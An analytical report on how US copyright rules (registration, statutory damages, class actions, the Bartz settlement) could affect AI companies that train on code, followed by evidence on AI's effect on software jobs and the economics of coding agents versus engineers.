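Under section 411 of the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, the owner of a US work must register it, or have the Office refuse registration, before suing for infringement. An owner can register after the infringement begins and then sue, but section 412 rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees in that case unless the owner registered within three months of first publishing the work.

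For example, suppose a programmer publishes a library in January 2024 and an AI company copies it in August 2025. If the programmer registered the library before the copying, they can seek statutory damages. If they register it in December 2026 and then sue, they can seek only actual damages and a share of the company's profits.

New training runs may not give the programmer a second chance to claim statutory damages. The Ninth Circuit treats a series of similar infringements by the same defendant as beginning with the first. If the company copied the library again in 2027, it could argue that the infringement began in 2025, before the programmer registered.

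Copyright owners have three years to sue, but each new infringing copy normally starts its own three-year period, so an owner who is too late to sue over an old training run may still be able to sue over a recent one. Anthropic has argued that the limit bars claims by authors who opted out of the *Bartz* settlement, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

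Section 411's registration requirement applies only to US works, so some foreign programmers can sue in the United States without registering. Section 412 has no exception for foreign works, so programmers who sue without registering cannot get statutory damages.

Publishers routinely register books because a book is finished when it comes out. A repository may change every week, and a registration covers only the version the owner submitted. Software companies register some of their products, but someone who gives code away has little reason to pay the fee.

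### The damages for 10,000 works

Suppose a court finds that an AI company infringed the copyright in 10,000 programs. The table compares a case in which the owners registered all of them in time with one in which they registered only 20.

| Award per work | 10,000 registered in time | 20 registered in time |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the minimum for an innocent infringer | $2 million | $4,000 |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $7.5 million | $15,000 |
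| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $300 million | $600,000 |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $1.5 billion | $3 million |

The owners of the other 9,980 programs could claim actual damages. If the court decided that a licence to train on each program would have cost $10, they would receive $99,800 in total. Each owner would first have to register their copyright, which costs more than $10, and pay a lawyer with no prospect of recovering the fees from the company.

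A company that trained almost entirely on unregistered code could therefore lose on fair use and still pay less in damages than it spent on its own lawyers. Copyright owners could still ask for an injunction, which does not require them to have registered before the infringement.

### What a class action would require

Owners with claims this small can realistically sue only as a group. In a class action, a few named owners represent everyone in the same position, and the result binds every member who does not opt out.

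Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for a class action. The class must be too large for its members to sue jointly, and they must share some legal or factual questions. The owners named as plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must represent the others fairly. In a claim for damages, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh individual ones and that a class action is better than separate suits. Copyright and patent classes had often failed because judges had to look at validity, similarity and damages for each work, according to White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025).

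#### How the authors succeeded in *Bartz*

In his *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained why he allowed a class of book owners to sue Anthropic over piracy. Anthropic had downloaded the pirate libraries' catalogues along with the books. For each book, the catalogue listed the title, the author, the ISBN (the standard number that identifies an edition) and a hash (a short code computed from the file, which a computer can compare with the hash of another copy). Alsup let the class go ahead on condition that its lawyers filed a list of every book with its registration number.

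He limited the class to books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent whose owners had registered them in time for statutory damages, so nobody would need to prove an individual loss. These limits also kept the class small. Anthropic had downloaded up to seven million pirated copies, including many duplicates, but the final list had 482,460 works.

Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, another pirated collection, which held 196,640 files. It had no catalogue, and some filenames were useless, such as one that was just "math". The authors' lawyers had not found a reliable way to identify the books.

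#### Why code would be harder

Proving which code a company copied should be easier than it was for Books3. Code datasets usually record the repository and path of each file, and hashes work on code as well as on books. Finding out who owns the code is the difficult part. A registration certificate does not normally list a GitHub address, a repository may have hundreds of contributors, and some of them may have written their parts for an employer. Alsup expected few disputes about ownership because authors and publishers are in business together and would settle them, but contributors to an open-source project may never have met.

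Licences also complicate infringement claims. A company that copied an MIT-licensed file in-house probably had permission, while one that copied an unlicensed file did not. GitHub and Microsoft also have permission from their users under the April 2026 terms. Google's licences for content on its own platforms could similarly complicate certification of a class action by authors and artists over its AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026).

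Lawyers might try to solve this by defining the class as everyone whose code the company used without permission. Judge Eumi Lee rejected a definition with a similar flaw in the Google case because she would have had to examine each person's claim to know who belonged to the class (Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rejects Artists' Class Definition in Google AI Lawsuit* (2025)). She tentatively accepted a revised version.

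A workable class action over code would define its members by facts that a computer can check, such as whether they registered a program before a certain date and published it in a repository without a licence file. The judge would then have far fewer individual questions to consider, but the class might have only a few hundred members.

Lee held a hearing on class certification in the Google case in February 2026 and paused the exchange of evidence until she decides, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. She had not ruled by late October, when Google was arguing that ownership, licensing and damages must be proved separately for each work (PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026)). Alsup rejected much the same argument, but his case involved two pirated collections of books, each with its own catalogue.

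Two articles in a New York University law journal disagree about whether training claims suit class actions. Nguyen and Porter argue that the claims fit Rule 23 very well, since the company did the same thing to everyone's work. Chang argues that courts cannot certify most classes that seek actual damages, because a judge would have to decide for each work whether the company used it, how it affected the model and whether its owner suffered harm.

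For code, Chang's first question is fairly easy to answer from the company's records. Harm is harder to establish, and most code owners could claim only actual damages because they did not register in time. Under current law, Chang's argument is stronger for a class of open-source programmers, while Nguyen and Porter's is stronger for a class limited to registered works, such as the one Alsup certified.

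### What the *Bartz* settlement says about price

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. That is about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 works before costs and fees, or roughly four times the ordinary statutory minimum, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals have followed.

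The sum reflects the risk Anthropic faced. According to the law firm Benesch, Anthropic calculated that it might have owed up to $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion in total. For the works on the final list, the range was $362 million to $72 billion.

The authors also faced risks in continuing the case. They might have lost at trial, and Anthropic had already asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification. Martínez-Olguín also noted that a very large verdict could have been a problem, because some courts have suggested that huge statutory awards to a large class might violate due process.

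The settlement is a poor guide to the price of training data because Anthropic was exposed to damages for keeping a pirated library, not for training. Alsup had already held that training was fair use and that keeping the library was not. Anthropic says that it used nothing from the two pirated collections to train its commercial models. Under the settlement, it must destroy the pirated files, and the class members give up claims over past copying. They keep any claims over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025, so the settlement does not license future training.

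Some authors asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its models or to set up a licensing scheme. Martínez-Olguín overruled them, saying these requests went beyond the settlement. Others objected that they were excluded because they had not registered their books. She overruled that objection too, since they can still sue separately.

Baker Botts' *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) concludes from the rulings on Anthropic and Meta that the way a company gets its data can create liability even if the training is fair use. Companies that train code models usually download code that its owners put online. The closest equivalent to a pirated library of books would be leaked source code or code taken from behind a paywall.

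If code owners got the *Bartz* price, the total would again depend on how many programs were registered. At $3,100 each, 10,000 registered programs would cost a company $31 million. If the owners of 1% of the repositories in The Stack v3 had registered in time, the total would be about $5.4 billion.

### Can a company do without the disputed code?

A ruling against training would also cost a company money if it had to replace the code. After Anthropic stopped training on pirated books, its models took a "performance hit", according to Alsup's certification order, and the company set out to recover by buying books of the same quality. Code is different because there is no second-hand market for abandoned repositories.

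The company would not have to replace all the code it trained on. Permissive licences already allow most training, and the GPL allows private copying. The clearest loss would be code without a licence, followed by code published for non-commercial use only. That is a large amount of text, but it includes fewer of the best projects, because companies avoid libraries without a licence and so popular projects tend to have one.

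#### Models trained on permitted code

In 2023, Hugging Face and ServiceNow's BigCode project trained StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, on permissively licensed code from The Stack, after letting programmers remove their repositories. StarCoder solved 33.6% of the HumanEval coding problems, about the same as an early OpenAI model that had powered Copilot, but GPT-4 had already reached 67%. StarCoder2 scored 46% in 2024, but its training data also included files without a licence, so its score does not show how well a model trained only on permissively licensed code would do.

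In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners trained two 7-billion-parameter models only on public-domain and openly licensed text, including code. The models performed about as well as Meta's two-year-old Llama 2 model of the same size.

The Dutch model GPT-NL is a more recent example. Its public training data includes about 232 billion tokens of permissively licensed code, according to van Oort and colleagues. That is about a twentieth of the code in The Stack v3. They included code partly because earlier research suggests that it improves a model's reasoning. GPT-NL is mainly meant to handle Dutch and English, so it is a weak test of coding ability.

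The leading commercial models now solve nearly every HumanEval problem, and no model trained only on permitted code has come close to them on harder work. The disputed code may not explain the gap, because StarCoder, the EleutherAI models and GPT-NL were also smaller and had much smaller budgets. StarCoder's result against the early Copilot model suggests that, at a similar size, permissive code was good enough. A fair test would be to train two large models with the same budget, one with the disputed code and one without. The companies that could afford this have no reason to publish the result while copyright owners are suing them.

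#### Synthetic data and users' sessions

Companies can also train on code that a model has written. Van Oort and colleagues accept synthetic text that a model has translated or reworded from a source they have permission to use. For example, they turned facts from the public-domain database Wikidata into Dutch sentences and had another model improve the wording. They reject text that a model generates without source material, because nobody can trace where it came from.

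That rule would exclude most synthetic code, since the models that write it have usually trained on public repositories. Copyright law is less strict, because a new function infringes only if it contains protected expression from an earlier one. A company could therefore filter out close matches to existing code and keep the rest.

Computers can also check code in ways they cannot check prose. A developer gives the model a programming task with automated tests, lets it try many times and adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that pass. The model learns from its own solutions, so the developer does not need a human-written solution for every task. But many of these tasks come from bugs in public projects, so the developer may still be copying somebody's repository to create them.

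Companies can also train on users' coding sessions, as GitHub has done with many Copilot users' sessions since April 2026. Unlike finished repositories, these sessions record how programmers correct a model's mistakes. A company needs many users to collect much of this data, so a ruling that made public code harder to use would favour companies that already have popular coding assistants.

#### Licensing

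AI companies can pay for code, but they have no simple way to buy permission from every owner. Anthropic told Judge Alsup that it could not have negotiated individual deals for books. He found that AI companies had always bought books at a blanket price, at a few set prices or at the ordinary retail price. Deals for code would probably be similar, with a flat fee paid to a company that owns a lot of it.

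The best-known agreements in this field are those Google and OpenAI made in 2024 with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code. Its users had already published their answers under a licence that allows commercial reuse with credit, if adaptations carry the same terms. So the two companies were paying at least partly for convenient access and a good relationship with the site.

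Finding the owners of the code could cost more than paying them. The administrator of the *Bartz* settlement expected to spend about $15 million, or $31 per book, on notifying owners and handling claims. Code owners may be harder to find, because books have publishers, ISBNs and registration certificates, while a repository may have only a username and an email address that no longer works.

### Indemnities for customers

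Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers indemnities, which are promises to defend them against copyright claims over AI output and pay the resulting damages. Microsoft extended its indemnity to paying business users of Copilot in 2023. People on free or individual plans usually get less protection or none.

Vendors commonly refuse to pay under these indemnities if the customer switched off a filter that blocks matching code, knew that the output was infringing, or caused the infringement by changing the output. A programmer who renames a few functions and combines the output with other code may therefore give the vendor a reason to dispute the claim.

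A vendor could also owe more if it has agreed to indemnify its customers. An owner normally gets one statutory award per work from each infringer, but separate customers who ship the same code may be separate infringers. If a coding assistant put the same registered library into 500 customers' products, the owner might seek 500 awards, totalling $375,000 at the ordinary minimum or $15 million at the ordinary maximum. The vendor would have to pay them under the indemnity even if it had a good defence of its own under *Cox*.

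An indemnity may pay for customers' lawyers and damages, but if a court ordered them to stop using the library, their engineers would still have to remove it from their products and write a replacement.

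## What has AI done to software jobs so far?

A company that uses AI to write software can dismiss some engineers and give their work to the AI, leave vacancies unfilled because the remaining engineers get more done, or keep hiring as before and build more software. The evidence to late 2026 shows that companies have mainly left vacancies unfilled, especially those young people would have taken, with little sign of mass dismissals.

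### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The three Stanford economists first released it in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

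Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, compared with about 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in the data to July 2025.

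Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49. Young people left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, but the gap opened because companies hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite a study of unemployment claims in California, though, that suggests more layoffs among exposed graduates.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, showed the same pattern for software developers alone in July 2026. Employment had fallen a lot among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen a little in the next-youngest groups, and grown in the older groups.

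The economists call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Their biggest difficulty is education. Young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points worse once the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. The larger figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, and the smaller one is better if graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.

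National surveys also show a smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. This matters less for software than for other work, because the gap in professional, information and financial services is similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration.

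The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the whole gap. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the fullest set of controls the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and earlier falls probably had other causes.

### Studies that found little or no effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and total employment. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, to official records of earnings and hours. They found no significant effect of AI on either. Their data end in 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents.

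These results are compatible with a large effect on the young. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a fall in their employment hardly changes the total. Dominski and Lee (2025) calculate in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* that, because workers under 30 were about a quarter of employment in their data, a fall of roughly 8% among them lowers the total by only 2%. They found no rise in unemployment among young people in exposed occupations. This suggests that fewer entered these jobs, not that more lost them, because someone who never got a first programming job isn't counted as an unemployed programmer.

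Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is harder to reconcile with the payroll study. According to a summary by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, it found that junior and senior hiring in highly exposed occupations were moving "broadly in parallel". If so, AI is not holding back beginners in particular. However, the New York research used job advertisements, while the Stanford economists counted people on payrolls. A company may advertise a junior job and then hire someone with five years' experience.

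### How many software developers are there?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,687,890 software developers in 2025, up from about 1.53 million in 2022. It separately counts "computer programmers", who mainly turn other people's designs into code. Their number fell from about 133,000 in 2022 to 92,230 in 2025, but that occupation had been shrinking for two decades. The Bureau pools three years of survey answers for each count, so a recent fall would show up late.

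In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto used a monthly household survey instead. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of US workers, and compared the growth in coders' jobs before and after the release of ChatGPT.

| Industries | Annual growth in coders' jobs before ChatGPT | Annual growth after |
|---|---|---|
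| All | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Those where more than 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| The rest | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Some of this slowdown might reflect weak industries rather than less demand for coders. If software companies are doing badly, their accountants lose jobs too. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff. Even after this adjustment, coder employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. With roughly 5.7 million coders, that means employers created about 170,000 fewer jobs a year.

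The adjustment assumes that a company in trouble cuts all its occupations equally. But a company short of money may well cancel new products first and keep the staff who sell the old ones, and then coders would be cut more than their colleagues even if AI had no effect.

Job advertisements had partly recovered by autumn 2026. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that US software listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen 20%. In November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. The two findings cover different employers, since many US software jobs are at banks, hospitals and manufacturers rather than technology companies. Advertisements are also a less reliable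 guide to hiring than they used to be. AI makes them easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers now post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

#### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) is a November report on white-collar work as a whole by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. Irwin and Brown estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. They attribute the gap to hires that employers never made, not to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

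They name AI as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. One finding points towards AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed.

The 1.5 million figure is weaker evidence than the payroll study because it compares employment with a projected trend rather than with another group of workers. The gap is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs projected. If white-collar job growth after 2019 would have been about two thirds of a percentage point a year lower anyway, that would explain the whole gap. The figure also covers far more workers than just programmers.

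### Explanations other than AI

#### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Many software companies spend investors' money for years before they make a profit, so higher rates hurt them badly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. They concede that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall.

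#### The hiring boom of the pandemic

Overhiring in 2021 and 2022 could explain some of the slump that followed, but not all of it. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and it has since fallen about 30. A return to normal accounts for about 13 of those 30 points and leaves about 17 unexplained.

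The case that over-hiring explains the slowdown is stronger for coders. Crane and Soto note that total coder employment is still fairly close to its 2016–2019 trend, so by that measure coders have lost little more than the gains of a boom. But the slowdown remains when Crane and Soto exclude the pandemic, or all of 2022 and 2023.

#### Tax on software research

Until 2022, US companies could deduct the cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they paid it. A change in section 174 of the tax code then made them spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work abroad. Suppose a start-up earns $2 million and spends $1.8 million on American developers. Under the old rule, it would pay tax on $200,000. Under the new one, it could deduct only a tenth of the developers' cost in the first year, so it would pay tax on $1.82 million.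 At the 21% corporate rate, its tax bill would rise from $42,000 to $382,200, more than the $200,000 it had left after paying them.

The tax change gave firms a good reason not to hire developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discount it because their results hold when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. This shows that something else was affecting young people in other exposed jobs, but it cannot show that the tax change did no harm in software, because the test leaves those jobs out. The timing is more informative, because the shortfall among young workers kept growing in the year after Congress restored the immediate deduction for US-based work in July 2025.

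#### Offshoring and remote work

A company that has learned to manage engineers who work from home can also manage engineers in another country. Economists disagree about how much this matters. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed the same method as closely as the ADP data allowed and did not find this. They also found the same decline in AI-exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This is decent evidence that remote work did not cause the decline in those jobs, but it leaves open how many programming jobs went abroad.

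#### A slow market for everyone

Employers of all kinds have been hiring and dismissing fewer people. This hurts new graduates most, because they don't already have jobs. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described in Fortune (2026), points to a general fall in job openings, not just AI.

### A natural experiment with Copilot

All these explanations apply to whole industries or the whole economy, so the best way to separate their effects from AI's is to compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times. But companies choose when to adopt it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that buying Copilot was associated with a 1.8% rise in the number of software engineers, but the buyers were already growing.

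They avoided this problem by using the dates of GitHub's contracts. Large companies that keep their code on GitHub Enterprise review their contracts on dates fixed before the business version of Copilot went on sale in 2023. GitHub can try to sell them Copilot at a review, so companies with an early review tended to get it sooner, for reasons unconnected with their hiring plans.

Raymond and Dillon followed 5,425 companies to June 2025. A year after a review, technical hiring was about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the share of companies using Copilot was 19 percentage points higher. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall came from the extra 19 companies in every 100 that used it, and their technical hiring fell by an estimated 36%. This estimate divides the fall in the logarithm of hiring, 0.087, by the rise in the share using Copilot, 0.193,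 which gives a fall of 0.45 in the logarithm, or 36%.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45% at these companies. Hiring for systems and infrastructure roles, which involve less coding, did not change detectably, and neither did the rate at which technical staff left. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts did not change in response to the reviews either, so general budget tightening at review time is unlikely to explain the drop.

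This is the strongest evidence that code models make companies hire fewer engineers, because companies with early and late reviews faced the same interest rates and tax rules. The estimates are still imprecise, with a plausible drop of 3% to 65% in technical hiring and 1% to 85% in hiring of junior software engineers. The total number of technical staff had not changed detectably after a year. Raymond and Dillon point out that the people these companies did not hire may have found work elsewhere, so the loss to the profession could be much smaller than 36%. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

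### How much faster does AI make an engineer?

During most of that experiment, Copilot completed lines of code and answered questions. Coding agents in 2026 read a repository, edit the files, run the tests and try again when the tests fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the longest software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length was a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and more than ten hours for the best models in early 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2026 that it generated three quarters.

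Controlled measurements show smaller gains than these figures suggest:

- In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with Copilot wrote a small web server 56% faster than programmers without it. The task was short, and everyone started from nothing.
- Cui and colleagues randomly gave Copilot to some of about 4,900 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most.
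- In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it, although they believed it had made them 20% faster.
- METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the returning developers were about 18% faster with AI. The range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

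The last result reflects the difficulty of measuring AI's effects as much as the effects themselves. The tools improve faster than researchers can test them, and it is getting hard to find programmers who will work without them.

The share of work AI saves is also smaller than the share of code it writes, because engineers still decide what to build, review the result and deal with failures. Suppose each engineer in a team of ten spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing and testing code, and an agent cuts this to 4 hours. Each engineer then needs 28 hours for the same work, so seven people could do what ten did. The company could dismiss three engineers, or wait for three to leave and not replace them, which matches the hiring data better. It could also keep all ten and build 43% more.

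The outcome depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. This company keeps all ten engineers if its customers want 43% more, and needs fourteen if they want twice as much. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that rising productivity in software has so far brought lower prices, new products and more developers. Crane and Soto think this is more likely in the long run than the short run, because businesses need time to think of new things to build.

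Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, treat software as the best test of AI's effect on jobs because the technology is furthest along there. The evidence fits their claim that AI hasn't replaced software engineers. Their claim that it won't is a forecast, and most of the data behind the studies above come from before companies could give an agent a full day's work.

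## Would a ruling against AI companies slow the replacement of engineers?

A copyright ruling could slow the replacement of engineers if it made code models much more expensive or noticeably worse. Price matters less than one might expect, because companies usually pay very little for an AI agent compared with the engineer who would otherwise do the work.

### When is an agent cheaper than an engineer?

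Suppose a task would take an engineer H hours, and each hour costs the company W. An agent can do the task for a price A, but an engineer then spends R hours reviewing and correcting the result. The company saves money by using the agent when

A + (W × R) < W × H

An agent saves money only if it costs less than the engineer's time it saves. An engineer who costs $100 an hour would cost $800 for an eight-hour task. A $20 agent that needs an hour of the engineer's review would bring the total to $120. The engineer working alone would be cheaper only if the agent's price rose above $700, which is 35 times as high.

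Figures for 2026 give nearly the same result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts median pay in these jobs at $64.44 an hour in 2025. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) shows that wages make up 70% of what private employers spend on their workers, so an hour of work costs about $92 with benefits. That is probably a little low, because it leaves out offices and managers.

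*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good data on the agent's price. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double output with AI. In April 2026 the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Developers averaged 44.3 pull requests (sets of changes proposed for a project) that month, so the company spent about $19 per pull request. Before the push for AI, developers had averaged 21.2 pull requests a month, or one for every 7.5 hours of a 160-hour month, so eight hours is a reasonable size for the task.

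Google's developers spend about an hour on average getting a change from submission to final approval, according to research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). The table uses that time and some longer ones. The engineer alone would cost $736.

| Review time | Cost of agent and review | Agent price at which the engineer is as cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $111 | $644, or 34 times the current price |
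| 4 hours | $387 | $368, or 19 times |
| 7 hours | $663 | $92, or 4.8 times |
| 8 hours | $755 | The engineer is already cheaper |

If an engineer's time costs $92 an hour, a $19 agent pays for itself when it saves more than about 12 minutes. Even with seven hours of review, the agent's price would have to rise almost fivefold before it cancelled the savings.

If the agent fails half the time and the engineer has to start from scratch after each failure, the average cost with a one-hour review is $479. Even then, the agent's price would have to rise more than 14-fold before the company preferred to use only the engineer.

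### How much do these costs vary?

The $19 is an average over very different jobs. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared 404 engineers over five weeks at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Among weeks with a similar number of saved code changes, the weeks near the top for spending on agents used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those near the bottom. Some of those tokens went to work that leaves no trace in the code, such as research and planning.

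The company that He and colleagues studied also spends heavily and sets no limit on tokens. Anthropic says its business customers spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month.

AI coding could become more expensive even without a copyright ruling. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can do leave out what the work costs. Gartner (2026), a market research company, predicts that AI coding costs will pass the average developer's salary by 2028. For the company in He and colleagues' study, spending would have to rise about 13-fold to reach the median salary. That is conceivable, since it rose 20-fold in the nine months to April 2026. If Gartner is right, a 25% royalty would cost a company about $2,800 a month per engineer, which is enough to make it reconsider replacing engineers.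 But a company would be unlikely to spend as much on agents as on salaries unless the agents were doing a great deal of work.

Spending per pull request at the same company rose more than tenfold over those nine months, and its developers used the agent more. This suggests that a keen company will accept a much higher bill than a royalty is likely to produce. It is not a clean test of a price rise, though, because the developers chose to use more tokens and their pull requests got larger.

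Other companies are less willing to pay. A developer at a games studio of about 5,000 people told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that the studio had not adopted Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too expensive. If a developer's time is worth $92 an hour, the tool would pay for itself by saving each developer a little over two hours a month. A studio that still turns it down has a fixed budget, and a royalty that raised the price might deter others like it.

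#### Review costs more than the agent

In the one-hour example, review accounts for $92 of the $111. A company that cut the review by 15 minutes would save $23, more than it would lose if the agent's price doubled.

Code from agents can be hard to review. Human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents.

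Companies may respond by reviewing less. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo more changes than before, though this is a crude measure of quality. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review no longer justifies its cost. That seems premature for software that handles money or medical records, but the less time a company spends on review, the less the agent's price matters.

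### Four possible outcomes

Four results cover most of the range that courts could reach. The table applies each to the eight-hour task, which costs $736 without an agent. The figures are based on the assumptions that customers pay any increase in full, that the royalty adds 25% to the price, and that a replacement model costs the same but needs 50% more review.

| Outcome | Agent's price | Total, if review took 1 hour before | Total, if review took 7 hours before |
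|---|---|---|---|
| Training is fair use | $19.00 | $111 | $663 |
| Damages of $1.5 billion for past training | $19.42 | $111 | $663 |
| A continuing royalty | $23.75 | $116 | $668 |
| An order to stop using the model or retrain it | $19.00 | $157 | $985 |

#### Training is fair use

If training is fair use, the agent's price stays the same. Copyright owners could still sue over outputs that reproduce their code.

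#### Damages for past training

A payment for past infringement doesn't change the cost of running a model. A vendor that raised prices to recover the money would risk losing customers to competitors that owed nothing.

Suppose a vendor could pass the full cost on to its customers. The $1.5 billion in the table is the size of the *Bartz* settlement. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it takes in $1.5 billion about every eight days. It would recover the money within a year by raising prices 2.2%. Its revenue is also growing quickly, up from just over $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Lipschultz and Metz 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). A much smaller company might go bankrupt, but its customers could move to another vendor.

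#### A continuing royalty

Nobody knows what royalty a court or a licensing body would set for code, so the 25% is only an illustration. Vendors probably couldn't absorb that much. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra, but that revenue also has to cover salaries and other costs. Mowshowitz puts the company's adjusted operating margin at only 11%, so a royalty above 11% of revenue would turn its profit into a loss unless prices rose.

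If customers paid the full 25%, each pull request would cost them $4.75 more. For the company in He and colleagues' study, that is $214 a month per developer, or 1.3% of the median developer's salary and benefits. Only tasks on which the agent saves between 12 and 15 minutes would go back to engineers.

Engineers could also avoid some of the royalty by using fewer tokens. At JetBrains, engineers saved only about 10% more changes in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Agarwal and colleagues did not show that the extra tokens caused the extra output, but the weak link suggests that many engineers could use fewer tokens without losing much output.

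#### An order to stop using a model or retrain it

An order against the model itself could make agents worse and so change which tasks a company gives them. Suppose three tasks would each take an engineer eight hours, and reviewing an agent's work on them takes one, four and seven hours. Using the agent for all three cuts the engineers' time from 24 hours to 12. With the weaker model in the table, the reviews take 1.5, 6 and 10.5 hours, so the company gives the last task back to an engineer and needs 15.5 hours in total. The order therefore restores 3.5 of the 12 hours of work that engineers had lost.

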